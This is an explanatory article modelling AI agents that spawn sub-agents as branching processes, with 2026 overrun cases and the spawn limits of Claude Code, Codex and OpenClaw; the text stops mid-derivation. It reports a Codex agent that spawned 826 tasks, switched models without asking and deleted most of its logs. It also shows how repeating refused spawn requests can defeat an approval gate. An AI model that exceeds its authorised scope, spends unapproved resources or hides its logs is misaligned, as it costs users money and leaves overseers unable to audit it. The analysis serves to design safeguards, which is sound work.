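# Branching process models of AI agents that create sub-agents, and how errors compound in the tree

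## Agents that create agents, and the mathematics of multiplying populations

A branching process is a mathematical model of a population in which each member has a random number of offspring, and the offspring reproduce in the same way. Nineteenth-century writers devised it to explain why family names vanish. Biologists have since applied it to new mutations, epidemiologists to outbreaks, and physicists to neutron chain reactions. In all these fields, researchers mostly want to know whether the population dies out and, if it doesn't, how fast it grows. The same questions now arise for software, because some AI systems can start other AI systems to help with a task, and those helpers can start helpers of their own.

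### Agents and sub-agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands or searching the web, and looks at each result before choosing the next action. The agent that receives the user's task is the root agent. Another agent that it starts to do part of the work is a sub-agent.

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, works this way. One of the usual reasons for delegating, given in its documentation, is that a language model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and a long job fills that window with material the agent will never need again. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of adding a feature to a large code base. The agent must trace how an existing service handles logins and find a date-formatting function, but it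 has no further use for the dozens of files it reads on the way. A sub-agent can do that search in its own context window and, as Anthropic puts it, return "only the summary". *Quine* (2026), a design that runs every agent as an ordinary operating-system process, has parents start children for the same reason, each with a smaller assignment.

Agents also create sub-agents to save time. Three sub-agents editing three separate files finish in roughly the time one sub-agent takes to edit one file. Sub-agents can also be specialised, with their own instructions, a narrower set of tools or a cheaper model. A reviewer that never saw the original conversation does not inherit blind spots from it.

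Every sub-agent uses tokens, the fragments of text by which providers bill for their models. Anthropic advises against delegating small jobs, steps that each need the full output of the previous step, and edits to the same file. *AgentSpawn* (2026), which describes a system that starts child agents during coding work, puts the break-even point at subtasks that would take a single agent more than 15 minutes. In its cost comparison, the share of completed tasks rose from 45% to 67%, and the tokens per task rose from 87,000 to 134,000.

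A sub-agent with a large piece of work has the same reasons to delegate as its parent had. In Claude Code it also has the means, since it keeps the tool for starting agents until it reaches a depth limit. The result is a tree:

```
depth 0               root                 fan-out 2
                     /    \
depth 1             A      B               fan-out: A 2, B 0
                   / \
depth 2           C   D                    fan-out: C 0, D 1
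                      |
depth 3               E                    fan-out: E 0
```

An agent's fan-out is the number of sub-agents it starts, and its depth is the number of delegation steps between it and the root. The total tree size, which counts every agent created in the run, is six here. A tree's size depends on choices that nobody knows in advance, so it makes sense to treat each agent's fan-out as random.

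### The Galton-Watson process

The mathematics of multiplying populations predates the work of Galton and Watson, after whom it is usually named. In March 1845, Bienaymé presented *De la loi de multiplication et de la durée des familles* to a Paris learned society. The paper considers the average number of sons who replace each man in the next generation. If that average is below one, families die out. If it is exactly one, they still die out, but more slowly. If it is above one, the probability of extinction rises over time towards a limit below one. Bienaymé gave the example of men who have either two sons or none, with equal probability. At three generations a century, about five out of a hundred such families would remain after 11 or 12 centuries.

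All of that is correct, but hardly anyone noticed it. In 1873 the scientist Francis Galton posed the problem of vanishing surnames to readers of the *Educational Times*. He and the mathematician and clergyman Henry Watson published a treatment of it in 1874, which is why the process is called the Galton-Watson process.

A branching process starts with one individual, here the root agent. Each individual independently has 0, 1, 2, … offspring with fixed probabilities a₀, a₁, a₂, …, called the offspring law, which is the same for every individual. Generation n consists of all the agents at depth n. The offspring mean, m = a₁ + 2a₂ + 3a₃ + …, is the average number of sub-agents that an agent starts. The process is subcritical if m < 1, critical if m = 1 and supercritical if m > 1.

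Watson and Galton, in *Extinction of Families*, packed the whole offspring law into a single function, which mathematicians now call the generating function:

f(s) = a₀ + a₁s + a₂s² + a₃s³ + …

If each sub-agent independently has some property with probability s, the probability that all k sub-agents of an agent have it is sᵏ. Averaging over k gives f(s), the probability that every sub-agent of a given agent has the property. An agent without sub-agents counts as meeting this condition. Most of the later analysis relies on two facts about f: f(1) = 1, because the probabilities add up to one, and the slope of f at s = 1 is m.

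In the example used throughout, each agent makes two attempts to start a sub-agent, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability p. An attempt may fail because the surrounding software or a person refuses it. The agent ends up with zero, one or two sub-agents with probabilities (1 − p)², 2p(1 − p) and p², respectively. The generating function is f(s) = (1 − p + ps)², and the offspring mean is m = 2p, which is 0.9 at p = 0.45 and 1.1 at p = 0.55.

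### How many agents to expect

If generation n − 1 has Z agents, generation n has mZ on average. Generation 0 is the root alone, so generation n averages mⁿ agents. At p = 0.45, the tenth generation averages 0.35 agents. At p = 0.55, the tenth generation averages 2.6 agents and the hundredth averages nearly 14,000.

Below the threshold, adding up the generations gives the mean total tree size:

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

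At p = 0.45, m is 0.9, so the expected size of the tree is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 agents. The same formula follows from the tree's structure. A tree consists of the root plus an average of m sub-trees, each with the same expected size T as the whole, so T = 1 + mT and therefore T = 1/(1 − m).

The formula is very sensitive near m = 1. Raising p, the chance that any single attempt succeeds, from 0.45 to 0.475 doubles the mean tree to 20 agents. At p = 0.495, less than five percentage points above the starting value, the mean is 100. An operator who pays for tokens would notice the increase while m was still too low for any tree to grow without end.

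Averages describe a large fleet of runs much better than a single run. Bovier and Kraut (2026), in *Stochastic individual-based models*, prove that the ratio of generation n to the starting population approaches mⁿ as the starting population grows. They also derive the variance for a single founder. At p = 0.55, their formula gives the tenth generation a standard deviation of 4.3 agents around a mean of 2.6. By that generation, 58% of runs have stopped, and the rest vary widely in size. Even at p = 0.45, where a run averages ten agents in total, 30% of runs never get beyond the root, and the others vary widely in size.

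### Whether the tree dies out

Let qₙ be the probability that generation n is empty, so that the tree has stopped by then. There are two ways for this to happen. The root may start no sub-agents at all. Or it starts some, and each of their sub-trees comes to an end within n − 1 generations. *Branching Processes* (2007), a set of online notes on the subject, points out why the second case is easy: the descendants of any one individual form a new branching process with the same offspring law as the original. Each sub-tree therefore ends in time with probability qₙ₋₁, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is what f measures, so

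qₙ = f(qₙ₋₁), starting from q₀ = 0.

A tree that has stopped stays stopped, so the numbers q₁, q₂, q₃, … can only rise, and being probabilities they cannot pass one. They approach a limit q, the extinction probability, and since f has no jumps, the limit satisfies

q = f(q).

This equation always has the solution q = 1 and may have another. Bovier and Kraut give a short proof that the sequence converges to the smallest non-negative solution. Let r be any non-negative solution. The sequence starts at 0, which is at most r. Since f never decreases, f(0) is at most f(r), which is r, and the same holds at every later step. The sequence therefore never exceeds r, so its limit is the smallest such solution.

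The threshold at m = 1 comes from the shape of the curve y = f(s) between s = 0 and s = 1. The curve starts at height a₀, bends upwards and meets the diagonal y = s at s = 1 with slope m. If m is at most one, the curve stays above the diagonal until s = 1, so f(s) = s has no solution below 1 and extinction is certain. (This excludes the trivial case in which every agent starts exactly one sub-agent and the chain never ends.) If m is above one, the curve is below the diagonal just before s = 1, so it must also meet the diagonal at a smaller value of s, which is q.

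In the example the equation is q = (1 − p + pq)². Subtract q from both sides and the result factorises:

(q − 1)(p²q − (1 − p)²) = 0

The solutions are 1 and ((1 − p)/p)². At p = 0.45 the second is bigger than 1, so q = 1 and every run ends. At p = 0.55 it is (0.45/0.55)² = 0.67, which leaves a third of the runs that never stop. Step by step the two cases develop like this:

| Depth n | Mean agents at depth n, p = 0.45 | Chance the tree has stopped by then | Mean agents at depth n, p = 0.55 | Chance the tree has stopped by then |
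|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 1.21 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 1.33 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.61 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 2.59 | 0.58 |
| no limit | 0 | 1 | grows without bound | 0.67 |

The early rows look rather alike, and a table of this kind misled Watson and Galton. They worked through a case in which a man has five chances of a son, each with probability 1/4, so that m = 1.25. They computed the cumulative share of surnames lost after each of the first ten generations, which rose from 0.237 to 0.533, and observed that q = 1 solves the equation. They wrongly concluded that all surnames tend to extinction, reasoning that a lost name never comes back and every generation brings a further chance of loss. The further losses shrink so fast that the total levels off at about 0.553. By their own figures, 109 names in a thousand were lost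 in the second generation, 27 in the fifth and 6 in the tenth.

*T. E. Harris and Branching Processes* recounts that Galton and Watson had the right equation for the extinction probability but missed its root below one. In *Some Notes on the History of Branching Processes, from my Perspective*, Jagers (2009) finds it strange that the correction took more than fifty years, since Bienaymé had already published the right answer. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave a largely correct answer between the wars, and a fully correct statement followed in 1930.

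*Computing the density of the Kesten-Stigum limit in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* (2026) states that a supercritical population goes extinct with probability q and otherwise grows without bound. The mean mⁿ understates the growth of the surviving runs because it counts extinct runs as zeros. At p = 0.55, a run that is still going at the tenth generation has an average of about six agents in that generation.

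In this example, the agents in a finished run of size N made 2N attempts to create sub-agents. Every agent except the root came from a successful attempt, so N − 1 attempts succeeded and N + 1 failed, and that exact pattern has probability pᴺ⁻¹(1 − p)ᴺ⁺¹. Every finished tree is therefore (0.45/0.55)² = 0.67 times as likely at p = 0.55 as at p = 0.45. All runs finish at p = 0.45, so 67% finish at p = 0.55, which agrees with the extinction probability derived earlier. Because the ratio is the same for every tree, the finished runs at p = 0.55 have the same distribution as runs at p = 0.45, including the mean size of ten agents. Somebody who studies only the logs of finished runs cannot tell the safe setting from the explosive one. The average fan-out in those logs doesn't help either, because a finished tree of N agents has N − 1 sub-agents, so its average fan-out is below one under any offspring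 law.

The offspring mean m also does not determine the extinction probability q by itself. Jagers mentions realistic patterns of human reproduction with a mean of 2 and an extinction probability of 0.75. Agents could be more extreme. Suppose an agent does the work itself nine times out of ten and otherwise starts 20 sub-agents. The mean is again 2, but solving q = 0.9 + 0.1q²⁰ gives q ≈ 0.92. A dozen test runs without runaway growth would then be quite likely, and they would be of little use in predicting the next run.

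### Many requests, few approvals

If each agent makes b attempts instead of two, the generating function becomes f(s) = (1 − p + ps)ᵇ and the offspring mean becomes m = bp, so the threshold is p = 1/b. When each agent requests eight sub-agents, the population is supercritical if more than one request in eight succeeds. Refusing most requests therefore doesn't guarantee that the population will die out. Similarly, in Watson and Galton's surname model, about 45% of lines continue for ever if each person makes five attempts and three quarters of attempts fail.

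Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, applied this to AI agents by treating p as the rate at which the software around an agent approves its requests to start another agent. The paper simulated the process and counted a run as escaped once it reached 100,000 agents.

| Attempts b | Approval rate p | Requests refused | m | Chance of never stopping, by theory | Share of simulated runs that escaped |
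|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 55% | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 45% | 1.1 | 0.331 | 0.329 |
| 4 | 0.275 | 72.5% | 1.1 | 0.230 | 0.228 |
| 8 | 0.138 | 86% | 1.1 | 0.199 | 0.209 |
| 8 | 0.188 | 81% | 1.5 | 0.641 | 0.651 |
| 8 | 0.375 | 62.5% | 3.0 | 0.974 | 0.974 |

In the row with p = 0.188, the software turns down four out of five requests, and nearly two thirds of the runs still escape. The three rows with m = 1.1 have different survival chances because the number of sub-agents an agent gets varies more when it makes more requests and each is less likely to be approved. With b = 8, the root has a 31% chance of getting no sub-agents, compared with 20% with b = 2.

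The last two columns match closely, which confirms the algebra and the simulator. The match is not evidence about how real agents behave, and Takashita does not claim that it is. Takashita's contribution is to point out that an approval rate, which many operators never measure, determines which of the two regimes applies.

How fast the escaping runs grow depends on m. At m = 3, Takashita's simulated populations reached 100,000 agents in a median of 11 generations. At m = 1.1, the mean tree needs more than ninety generations to reach that size. At the threshold, with b = 2 and p = 0.5, extinction is certain but can be slow. About 2% of runs are still active after 200 generations, and the mean total tree size is infinite.

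Takashita concludes that denial is unnecessary below the threshold and insufficient above it. The second claim holds for any approval rate p that stays above 1/b, where b is the number of attempts per agent. The first is too strong, because refusals are very often what keeps p below 1/b, and further refusals still save money. With two attempts per agent, cutting the approval rate from 0.45 to 0.25 shrinks the mean tree from ten agents to two.

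It is hard for an operator to keep the offspring mean m below the threshold, because the operator sets only the approval rate p, and the agent decides how many requests b to make. Suppose an agent makes three requests with an approval rate of 0.3, so that m = 0.9. If it repeats each refused request once, and the second decision is independent of the first, each request is approved with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and the offspring mean rises to 1.53. The tree was certain to die out but will now probably grow without end, even though the approval rule has not changed.

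### What the model assumes

The results above rest on three assumptions, and agents can break each of them.

The first is independence, meaning that agents don't affect what other agents do. Jagers calls this proper as an idealisation but far from reality. Takashita notes that software that remembers its earlier refusals would violate it. Agents that share a tendency would violate it too. In Claude Code, a sub-agent started by another sub-agent runs by default on its parent's model, so a model that tends to delegate too much would do so throughout that branch. Cooperation would also violate independence. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models agents that work together to gain computing resources and start more agents, with a growth rate that depends on how many agents already exist.

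The second is that the offspring law stays the same at every depth. Watson and Galton admitted that this was not strictly true of families and hoped that the variation was slow. With agents, the law can change abruptly. A sub-agent at Claude Code's depth limit loses the tool for starting others, so its fan-out drops to zero. Tasks also tend to shrink as agents divide them, so deeper agents have less reason to delegate. Some versions of the process allow for such changes. *Modeling electrical distribution networks with inhomogeneous Galton-Watson trees* (2025) uses one whose offspring law changes from generation to generation. The mean size of generation n is then the product of the offspring means at each depth above it, so a tree can widen for several levels and still be certain to end.

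The third assumption is that resources never run out. Real agents draw on a common pool of money, tokens and machines, and in Claude Code every sub-agent's requests count towards the same usage limits as the main conversation. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026), which models how claims multiply in a team of agents as a branching process, lists limits on agents, context, communication capacity and task depth as the constraints that keep its cascades finite. Unbounded growth is therefore a property of the model, while an actual supercritical run continues until it uses up something it needs or a person or a rule stops it.

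## Runs that grew out of bounds in 2026

Some agent runs in 2026 continued until a person noticed the cost. They grew in different ways, and only one looks like a multiplying population.

### 826 tasks from one prompt

*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) describes a run of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, on 10 July 2026. The user asked it to check the user interface of one product module. Codex created 826 child tasks, and the work spread to back-end infrastructure, logins, audits and release preparation, at an estimated cost of $78,000. The user had no spending limit, and no alert went off. Codex also switched from GPT-5.5 to a stronger model setting, GPT-5.6 Sol/Ultra, without asking. The programmer Simon Willison describes Sol Ultra as a mode that "makes aggressive use of sub-agents", so the switch may well have raised the offspring mean partway through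 the run.

All of this comes from a single secondary report, and the dollar figure is particularly uncertain. According to Cross, counters on the user's own machine logged about 147.9 billion tokens for 104 of the tasks. Even if the other 722 tasks had been free, $78,000 would come to only 53 cents per million tokens. That rate is plausible if most of the tokens were cached text, which is billed at a discount when the model rereads it. Another Codex user, who posted *GPT-5.6* on OpenAI's forum, first described 9.31 billion logged tokens as billed but withdrew the claim because 97.9% of them were cached text.

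It is also unclear whether the tasks were nested. Cross calls them parallel and writes that the agent created them, which suggests that a single agent started all 826. But Cross also blames the lack of a recursion depth limit, which would have mattered only if child tasks started their own tasks. The agent deleted most of its logs. About 2,550 threads survived on the user's machine, with metadata but no record of what the agents did.

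### What the size of a run reveals about m

Suppose that the tasks did form a random tree. Its size might then be evidence that the offspring mean m was at or above one. To judge that, one needs the probability that a tree with a given m gets so large. The Otter-Dwass formula, after the mathematicians Richard Otter and Meyer Dwass, provides it. If T is the total tree size and X₁, X₂, … are independent draws from the offspring law, then

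P(T = n) = (1/n) × P(X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ = n − 1)

The fan-outs must add up to n − 1 because every agent except the root is the sub-agent of some other agent. The factor 1/n is there because the order of the fan-outs matters too. We can go through the tree with a waiting list that starts with the root. Each step crosses one agent off the list and adds that agent's sub-agents. The tree is complete when the list is empty, so for a tree of n agents the list must first become empty at step n. With fan-outs of 2, 0 and 0, the order 2, 0, 0 works, but 0, 2, 0 and 0, 0, 2 both empty the list after one step. In general, if n fan-outs add up to n − 1, exactly one of the n rotations of the sequence keeps the list from emptying before step n. All n rotations are equally likely, which gives the factor 1/n.

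At m = 1, the sum of n fan-outs averages n, so n − 1 is a typical value. The chance that the sum is exactly n − 1 shrinks like 1/√n, and the factor 1/n makes the probability of a tree of size n shrink like n^(−3/2). The probability of a tree of size n or larger then shrinks like 1/√n, so making n a hundred times larger makes such a tree only ten times rarer. When m is below 1, the sum averages mn and must exceed that average by about (1 − m)n to reach n − 1. This gap widens with n, and the probability falls exponentially.

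To calculate probabilities, we can assume Poisson offspring, the distribution that arises when an agent has many chances to delegate and rarely takes any given one. The formula then becomes P(T = n) = e^(−mn)(mn)^(n−1)/n!. The last column below is for the 826 tasks plus the root.

| Offspring mean m | Mean tree size | Chance of at least 100 agents | Chance of at least 827 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
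| 0.8 | 5 | 0.14% | 4 in a trillion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% | 3 in 100,000 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 8.0% | 2.8% |
| 1.1 | infinite | 19% | 18% |

A tree of this size is more than 800 times as likely at the threshold as at m = 0.9. But the runs that reach the news are the worst of a great many, so this ratio is not the strong evidence it would be for a run picked at random. A million runs would produce about 30 trees this large at m = 0.9 and almost certainly none at m = 0.8. So one such tree among a million runs is good evidence against m = 0.8 but no evidence against m = 0.9.

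The chance that a run reaches at least 827 agents depends on the assumption that the number of sub-agents each agent starts follows a Poisson distribution. If an agent instead starts 20 sub-agents 4.5% of the time and otherwise works alone, the mean number of sub-agents per agent is still 0.9, but the chance rises to 0.24%, about seventy times the Poisson figure.

The test does not work if one agent started all 826 tasks, because the formula uses only the total number of agents and ignores how they are arranged. A Poisson tree with 827 agents is typically about 70 levels deep, whatever the value of m, but this tree would have only one level below the root. The chance that an agent with a Poisson mean of one starts 826 sub-agents is less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰, so the root cannot have followed the distribution that the table assumes. The other 826 agents would have delegated nothing, which suggests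 an offspring mean close to zero for every agent except the root. Such a run would be very wide but would not grow without end. A limit on how many sub-agents each agent can start would have prevented some of the tasks, while a rule against delegation by sub-agents would have prevented none.

### Loops

A run can also grow out of bounds without hundreds of sub-agents, as a chain in which each step leads to one more. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. In this case, which involved no attacker, a financial company's agent for reconciling account anomalies came upon a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, and in under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls to paid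 services, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

A loop of this kind is a tree with fan-out one, though its members are attempts by one agent and not separate agents. If each attempt leads to another with probability r and otherwise ends the run, the offspring mean is r and the average number of attempts is 1/(1 − r). At r = 0.99, an agent averages 100 attempts and has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of reaching 1,000. Churchill writes that each attempt set off a burst of paid calls, so there were fewer attempts than calls. But there were probably still enough attempts that r must have been extremely close to one, presumably because the same value made the same tool fail every time.

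The offspring mean m of a loop can't exceed one, so a loop never becomes supercritical. It grows by a steady amount per minute instead of multiplying, but at over $3 per call that was enough to make the run expensive. An operator who watched only for m > 1 would have missed the problem. Churchill's remedy is a spending ceiling that the software checks before each paid call, and a rule that the agent stops and asks for help when it meets an error it can't resolve. At this price, a $500 ceiling would have ended the run after about 150 calls.

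Agents can also loop while they wait for something. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* describes a goal mode in Codex that restarts the model 0.03 seconds after every turn and requires it to check again to prove that it is waiting. Each check reads a context of hundreds of thousands of tokens. In the company's archive of 3,808 sessions, the 52 that used goal mode accounted for half of all input tokens, so the average goal-mode session used about 70 times as many input tokens as the average session without it.

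### Few agents, many tokens

A run can also become very large without much delegation or any malfunction. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, by the developer account rulestack, describes a single prompt that kept Claude Code working for 23 hours in November. The run used about 45 times as many tokens as the same agent's median run, which used 79.8 million. Twenty-two teammates, agents that kept running instead of finishing after one small job, used 2.34 billion of the tokens. They averaged 106 million each, more than the median run.

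Tree size is a poor guide to cost here because the model rereads its accumulated context at every step, so an agent's token use grows faster than its number of steps. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, an agent reads about 10 million tokens in its first 100 steps and about 40 million in its first 200. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples token use, at least until the context window is full. Most of these tokens are cached text at a lower price (97% of the tokens in rulestack's median run were cache reads), so the bill grows more slowly than the token count. Even so, a limit on tokens would have affected this run, while a limit on the number of agents would hardly have done so.

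### Khan's catalogue of overruns

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected reports of budget overruns from the public bug trackers of 21 open-source agent projects, covering 2023 to early 2026. Each project had at least 1,000 GitHub stars. Khan searched for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports. A report qualified if it gave a loss in dollars or tokens, if it described a specific mechanism, or if a maintainer acknowledged the wider problem. Khan counts 63 of the 110 as confirmed incidents. The others are 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for missing budget features and 5 borderline cases.

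Khan sorted all 110 entries by cause:

| Cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs that the operator cannot see properly | 22 |
| Prompts that keep growing | 13 |
| Storage amplification | 13 |
| No way to set a budget | 12 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 |
| Provider settings that the software silently drops | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

Delegation accounts for a tenth of the entries and retry loops for about a quarter. These proportions are rough, because two people who sorted the same entries agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Khan says the line between retry loops and delegation is one of the blurred ones. The two raters agreed much better (a kappa of 0.84) on whether an entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's acknowledgement or a feature request.

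Khan searched for failures, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur in many projects but not how often agents overrun. To reduce this bias, Khan also examined 20 popular projects chosen without budget-related keywords and found qualifying reports in 12 of them. The largest single loss in the main catalogue is about $2,150, far less than the losses in the two headline cases of 2026. Maintainers often fixed reported bugs within a day or two, but Khan found no case where anyone prevented an overrun before it had cost at least one user money.

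### A budget that agents cannot copy

Many existing safeguards count steps or check spending after each call returns. Khan tested five of them on a retry loop with a two-cent limit, and all five overspent in all 30 of their runs. Step limits don't cap spending because some steps cost much more than others, and a check after the call can't stop the call that exceeds the limit. Khan's alternative reserves a cautious estimate of the cost before each call and refuses the call if the remaining budget is too small. It never overspent, but with a single agent, a four-line Python counter that used the same estimate didn't overspend either.

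Delegation makes a budget harder to enforce because several agents may check it at the same moment. Khan reproduced the problem with three sub-agents and a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each call was estimated at 31 units and actually cost 23. In all 30 runs, the three sub-agents checked the budget before any of them had recorded its spending, so together they spent 69 units. The overspending grows with fan-out, since every sub-agent that checks before any spending is recorded sees the full budget.

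A lock, which makes the sub-agents take turns reserving money, eliminated the overspending. Khan's own solution uses the programming language Rust, whose compiler can enforce that a value has only one owner. An agent can divide its budget among its sub-agents, but the compiler rejects any program that lets it copy the budget or keep spending what it has given away. This version never overspent in Khan's tests either, so its advantage over the lock is that a programmer can't forget to use it.

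Dividing the money in advance can leave every sub-agent with too little to make a call. With 60 units, each of the three sub-agents got 20, less than the estimate for one call, so all three had to refuse their work. The version with the lock completed one sub-agent's call with the same money. With 100 units, all three calls went ahead.

In a larger tree, a budget that agents can divide but not copy limits total spending whatever the offspring mean is. If every agent needs a minimum amount to act, the budget also limits the number of active agents and the depth they can reach. When each agent divides its whole budget equally among three sub-agents, an agent at depth 5 receives 1/243 of the original budget. Khan also tried a shared pool with four sub-agents in Rig, an existing Rust framework. They stayed within a limit of five cents, but the pool was first-come, first-served, and one made eleven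 calls while another made two.

The guarantee depends on the cost estimates. Khan's default estimate reserves four to six times the actual cost, which ties up money and rejects work the budget could cover. Providers bill for reasoning models' hidden tokens, which can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible text, so Khan recommends the provider's own limits as the main control for these models. The guarantee also depends on accurate usage reports from the provider. In a simulation where the provider reported half the true cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions overspent. None of the 21 projects in the catalogue is written in Rust, so the practical fix for most existing agents is a shared counter with a correct lock.

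## The limits built into Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw

Khan's budgets limit what a run can spend. Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw (an open-source agent that people run on their own machines) rely mainly on two other limits. A depth cap stops agents below a set depth from starting sub-agents, and a concurrency cap limits how many agents run at once. By default, none of these products appears to limit the total number of agents a run can create.

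| Product | Depth cap | Concurrency cap | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | 3 | 20 sub-agents | None |
| Codex, May 2026 | 1 | 6 threads | None by default |
| OpenAI's API, November 2026 | None | 3 sub-agents | None |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 8 runs, and 5 active children per agent | None listed |

### What each product allows

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes three layers of sub-agents below the main conversation. An agent in the third layer does its work itself and returns one summary. Anthropic's example of useful nesting is a reviewer that starts a separate checker for each problem it finds. When 20 sub-agents are running, an attempt to start another fails, and the error message includes an instruction to the model not to retry. Users can change both the number of layers and the limit of 20 running sub-agents.

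The cap of 20 doesn't always apply. The software doesn't check the limit when Claude resumes a finished sub-agent, so the number running can pass 20. Sessions that use the ultracode setting are exempt. Agent teams and workflows, which are scripts that Claude writes to direct other agents, have their own limits, so the 22 teammates in rulestack's run did not count towards the 20. Anthropic (2026) introduced workflows in May for "dozens to hundreds of subagents". Workflows now have a default guideline of fewer than 15 agents, which the software doesn't enforce.

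OpenAI's *Subagents* lists Codex's default limits as a depth of 1 and six open threads, where a thread is one agent's conversation. In that version, Codex starts sub-agents only when the user asks. OpenAI warns that a higher depth setting "can turn broad delegation instructions into repeated fan-out". One of its sample prompts asks for a separate agent for each of six points in a code review. If every sub-agent applied that instruction to its own part, the tree would have 7 agents in total with a depth limit of 1, 43 with a limit of 2 and 259 with a limit of 3, counting the main agent.

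The Codex defaults have since become less clear. In April, the developer jif-oai gave a newer version of the multi-agent system a default of four threads, including the root, which leaves room for three sub-agents (*Commit Graph*, 2026). OpenAI's *示例配置*, a Chinese edition of its sample configuration, excludes the root from the count and leaves the default to Codex. It shows no depth setting, but it omits some of the available settings, so the depth cap may still exist. Vaughan explains in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* that Codex can also delegate without a request from the user if the operator selects a "proactive" mode.

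Developers who build their own agents on OpenAI's API face fewer limits. OpenAI allows three sub-agents at a time across the whole tree by default, and sets no fixed limit on depth or on the total number of sub-agents.

OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives the deepest default limit, five levels, which is also the maximum a user can set. Each agent can have five active children, and eight sub-agents can run at once. This page describes the limit of eight as global, but OpenClaw's pages are inconsistent on that point. If a user stops an agent, OpenClaw also stops its descendants.

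### Two months of changes to Claude Code

Anthropic changed its limits repeatedly in the summer of 2026. In the second week of June, Anthropic (2026) announced that sub-agents could start their own sub-agents, with a cap of five levels "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". At first, the cap did not work for foreground sub-agents, which make the main conversation wait. They could nest without limit until Anthropic fixed the bug. The rest of the history comes from Anthropic's changelog (2026).

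| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 July | Agents become less likely to hand their entire task to another sub-agent |
| 17 July | A session can start at most 200 sub-agents by default |
| 21 July | At most 20 sub-agents can run at once, and nesting is off by default |
| 24 July | Nesting returns, to depth 3 |
| 7 August | The limit of 200 per session disappears |

The 7 July change addressed chains in which each agent delegates all its work. Such a chain wastes tokens but, like a loop, does not multiply the number of agents. Anthropic introduced the limit of 200 to prevent "runaway delegation loops", and the limit of 20 so that one message could not start an unbounded number of background agents. Anthropic did not explain in the changelog why it reduced the limit from five levels to three.

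### What a depth cap bounds

Generation n of a branching process averages mⁿ agents, so a tree cut off at depth d has a mean size of

S = 1 + m + m² + … + m^d

Multiplying both sides by m gives

mS = m + m² + m³ + … + m^(d+1)

If we subtract the first line from the second, everything cancels except the two end terms. That leaves (m − 1)S = m^(d+1) − 1, so

S = (m^(d+1) − 1)/(m − 1)

At m = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but the sum is then just d + 1.

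| Offspring mean m | Depth cap 1 | Depth cap 3 | Depth cap 5 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 7.7 | infinite |
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 63 | infinite |
| 5 | 6 | 156 | 3,906 | infinite |
| 20 | 21 | 8,421 | 3,368,421 | infinite |

Choosing a limit of three levels instead of five barely changes the tree's size near the threshold, but greatly reduces it when agents delegate freely. In a full tree with fan-out 5, four fifths of the agents are in the deepest layer, so removing that layer shrinks the tree to about a fifth of its size. Going from five levels to three reduces it from 3,906 agents to 156.

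A depth cap limits the size of the tree only if something also limits fan-out. Otherwise, an agent can make the tree arbitrarily large at depth 1 by starting more sub-agents. Codex has an experimental tool that reads a table and starts one worker for each row, so a table of 5,000 rows produces 5,000 agents, all at depth 1.

OpenClaw's limit of five children per agent applies only to active children. When one finishes, the parent can start another. An agent can therefore have 50 children over its lifetime, and the whole tree can grow beyond 3,906 agents.

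A depth cap can also raise token use, because an agent at the limit must do its whole task alone. An agent rereads its growing context at each step, so one that does a job of 400 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens, reads about 160 million tokens. If the job divides cleanly among four sub-agents that do 100 steps each, they read about 40 million tokens between them, a quarter as many.

### What a concurrency cap bounds

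With 20 slots and jobs that take six minutes, each slot handles ten jobs an hour, so the tree can grow by at most 200 agents an hour. For the same jobs, the limit would be 80 agents an hour with OpenClaw's eight slots and 60 with Codex's six. Twenty slots could run 4,600 agents in 23 hours, the length of rulestack's run. Shorter jobs allow more agents per hour but don't raise spending much, since 20 agents are using tokens at any moment either way.

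This turns exponential growth into linear growth. With six-minute generations, Takashita's simulated trees at m = 3 would typically reach 100,000 agents in a little over an hour. With twenty slots, they would take at least 500 hours, or about three weeks, which gives the operator much more time to notice.

Whether a concurrency cap also limits the total depends on what happens to refused requests. Suppose that refusals are final, and that each running agent is always m times as likely to start a sub-agent next as to finish. Without a cap, it would start m sub-agents on average. The mean total for a run that begins with one agent and has K slots, including that agent's, follows from counting how many agents are running each time one finishes:

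1. The run ends once, so exactly one agent finishes while it is the only one running.
2. Whenever the number running rises from n to n + 1, it must later fall back. There are therefore as many starts with n agents running as finishes with n + 1 running.
3. With n agents running and a slot free, starts are on average m times as frequent as finishes. The mean number of finishes with n + 1 running is thus m times the mean number with n running.

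The mean number of finishes is 1 with one agent running, m with two, m² with three, and so on up to K. Every agent finishes once, so the mean total tree size is

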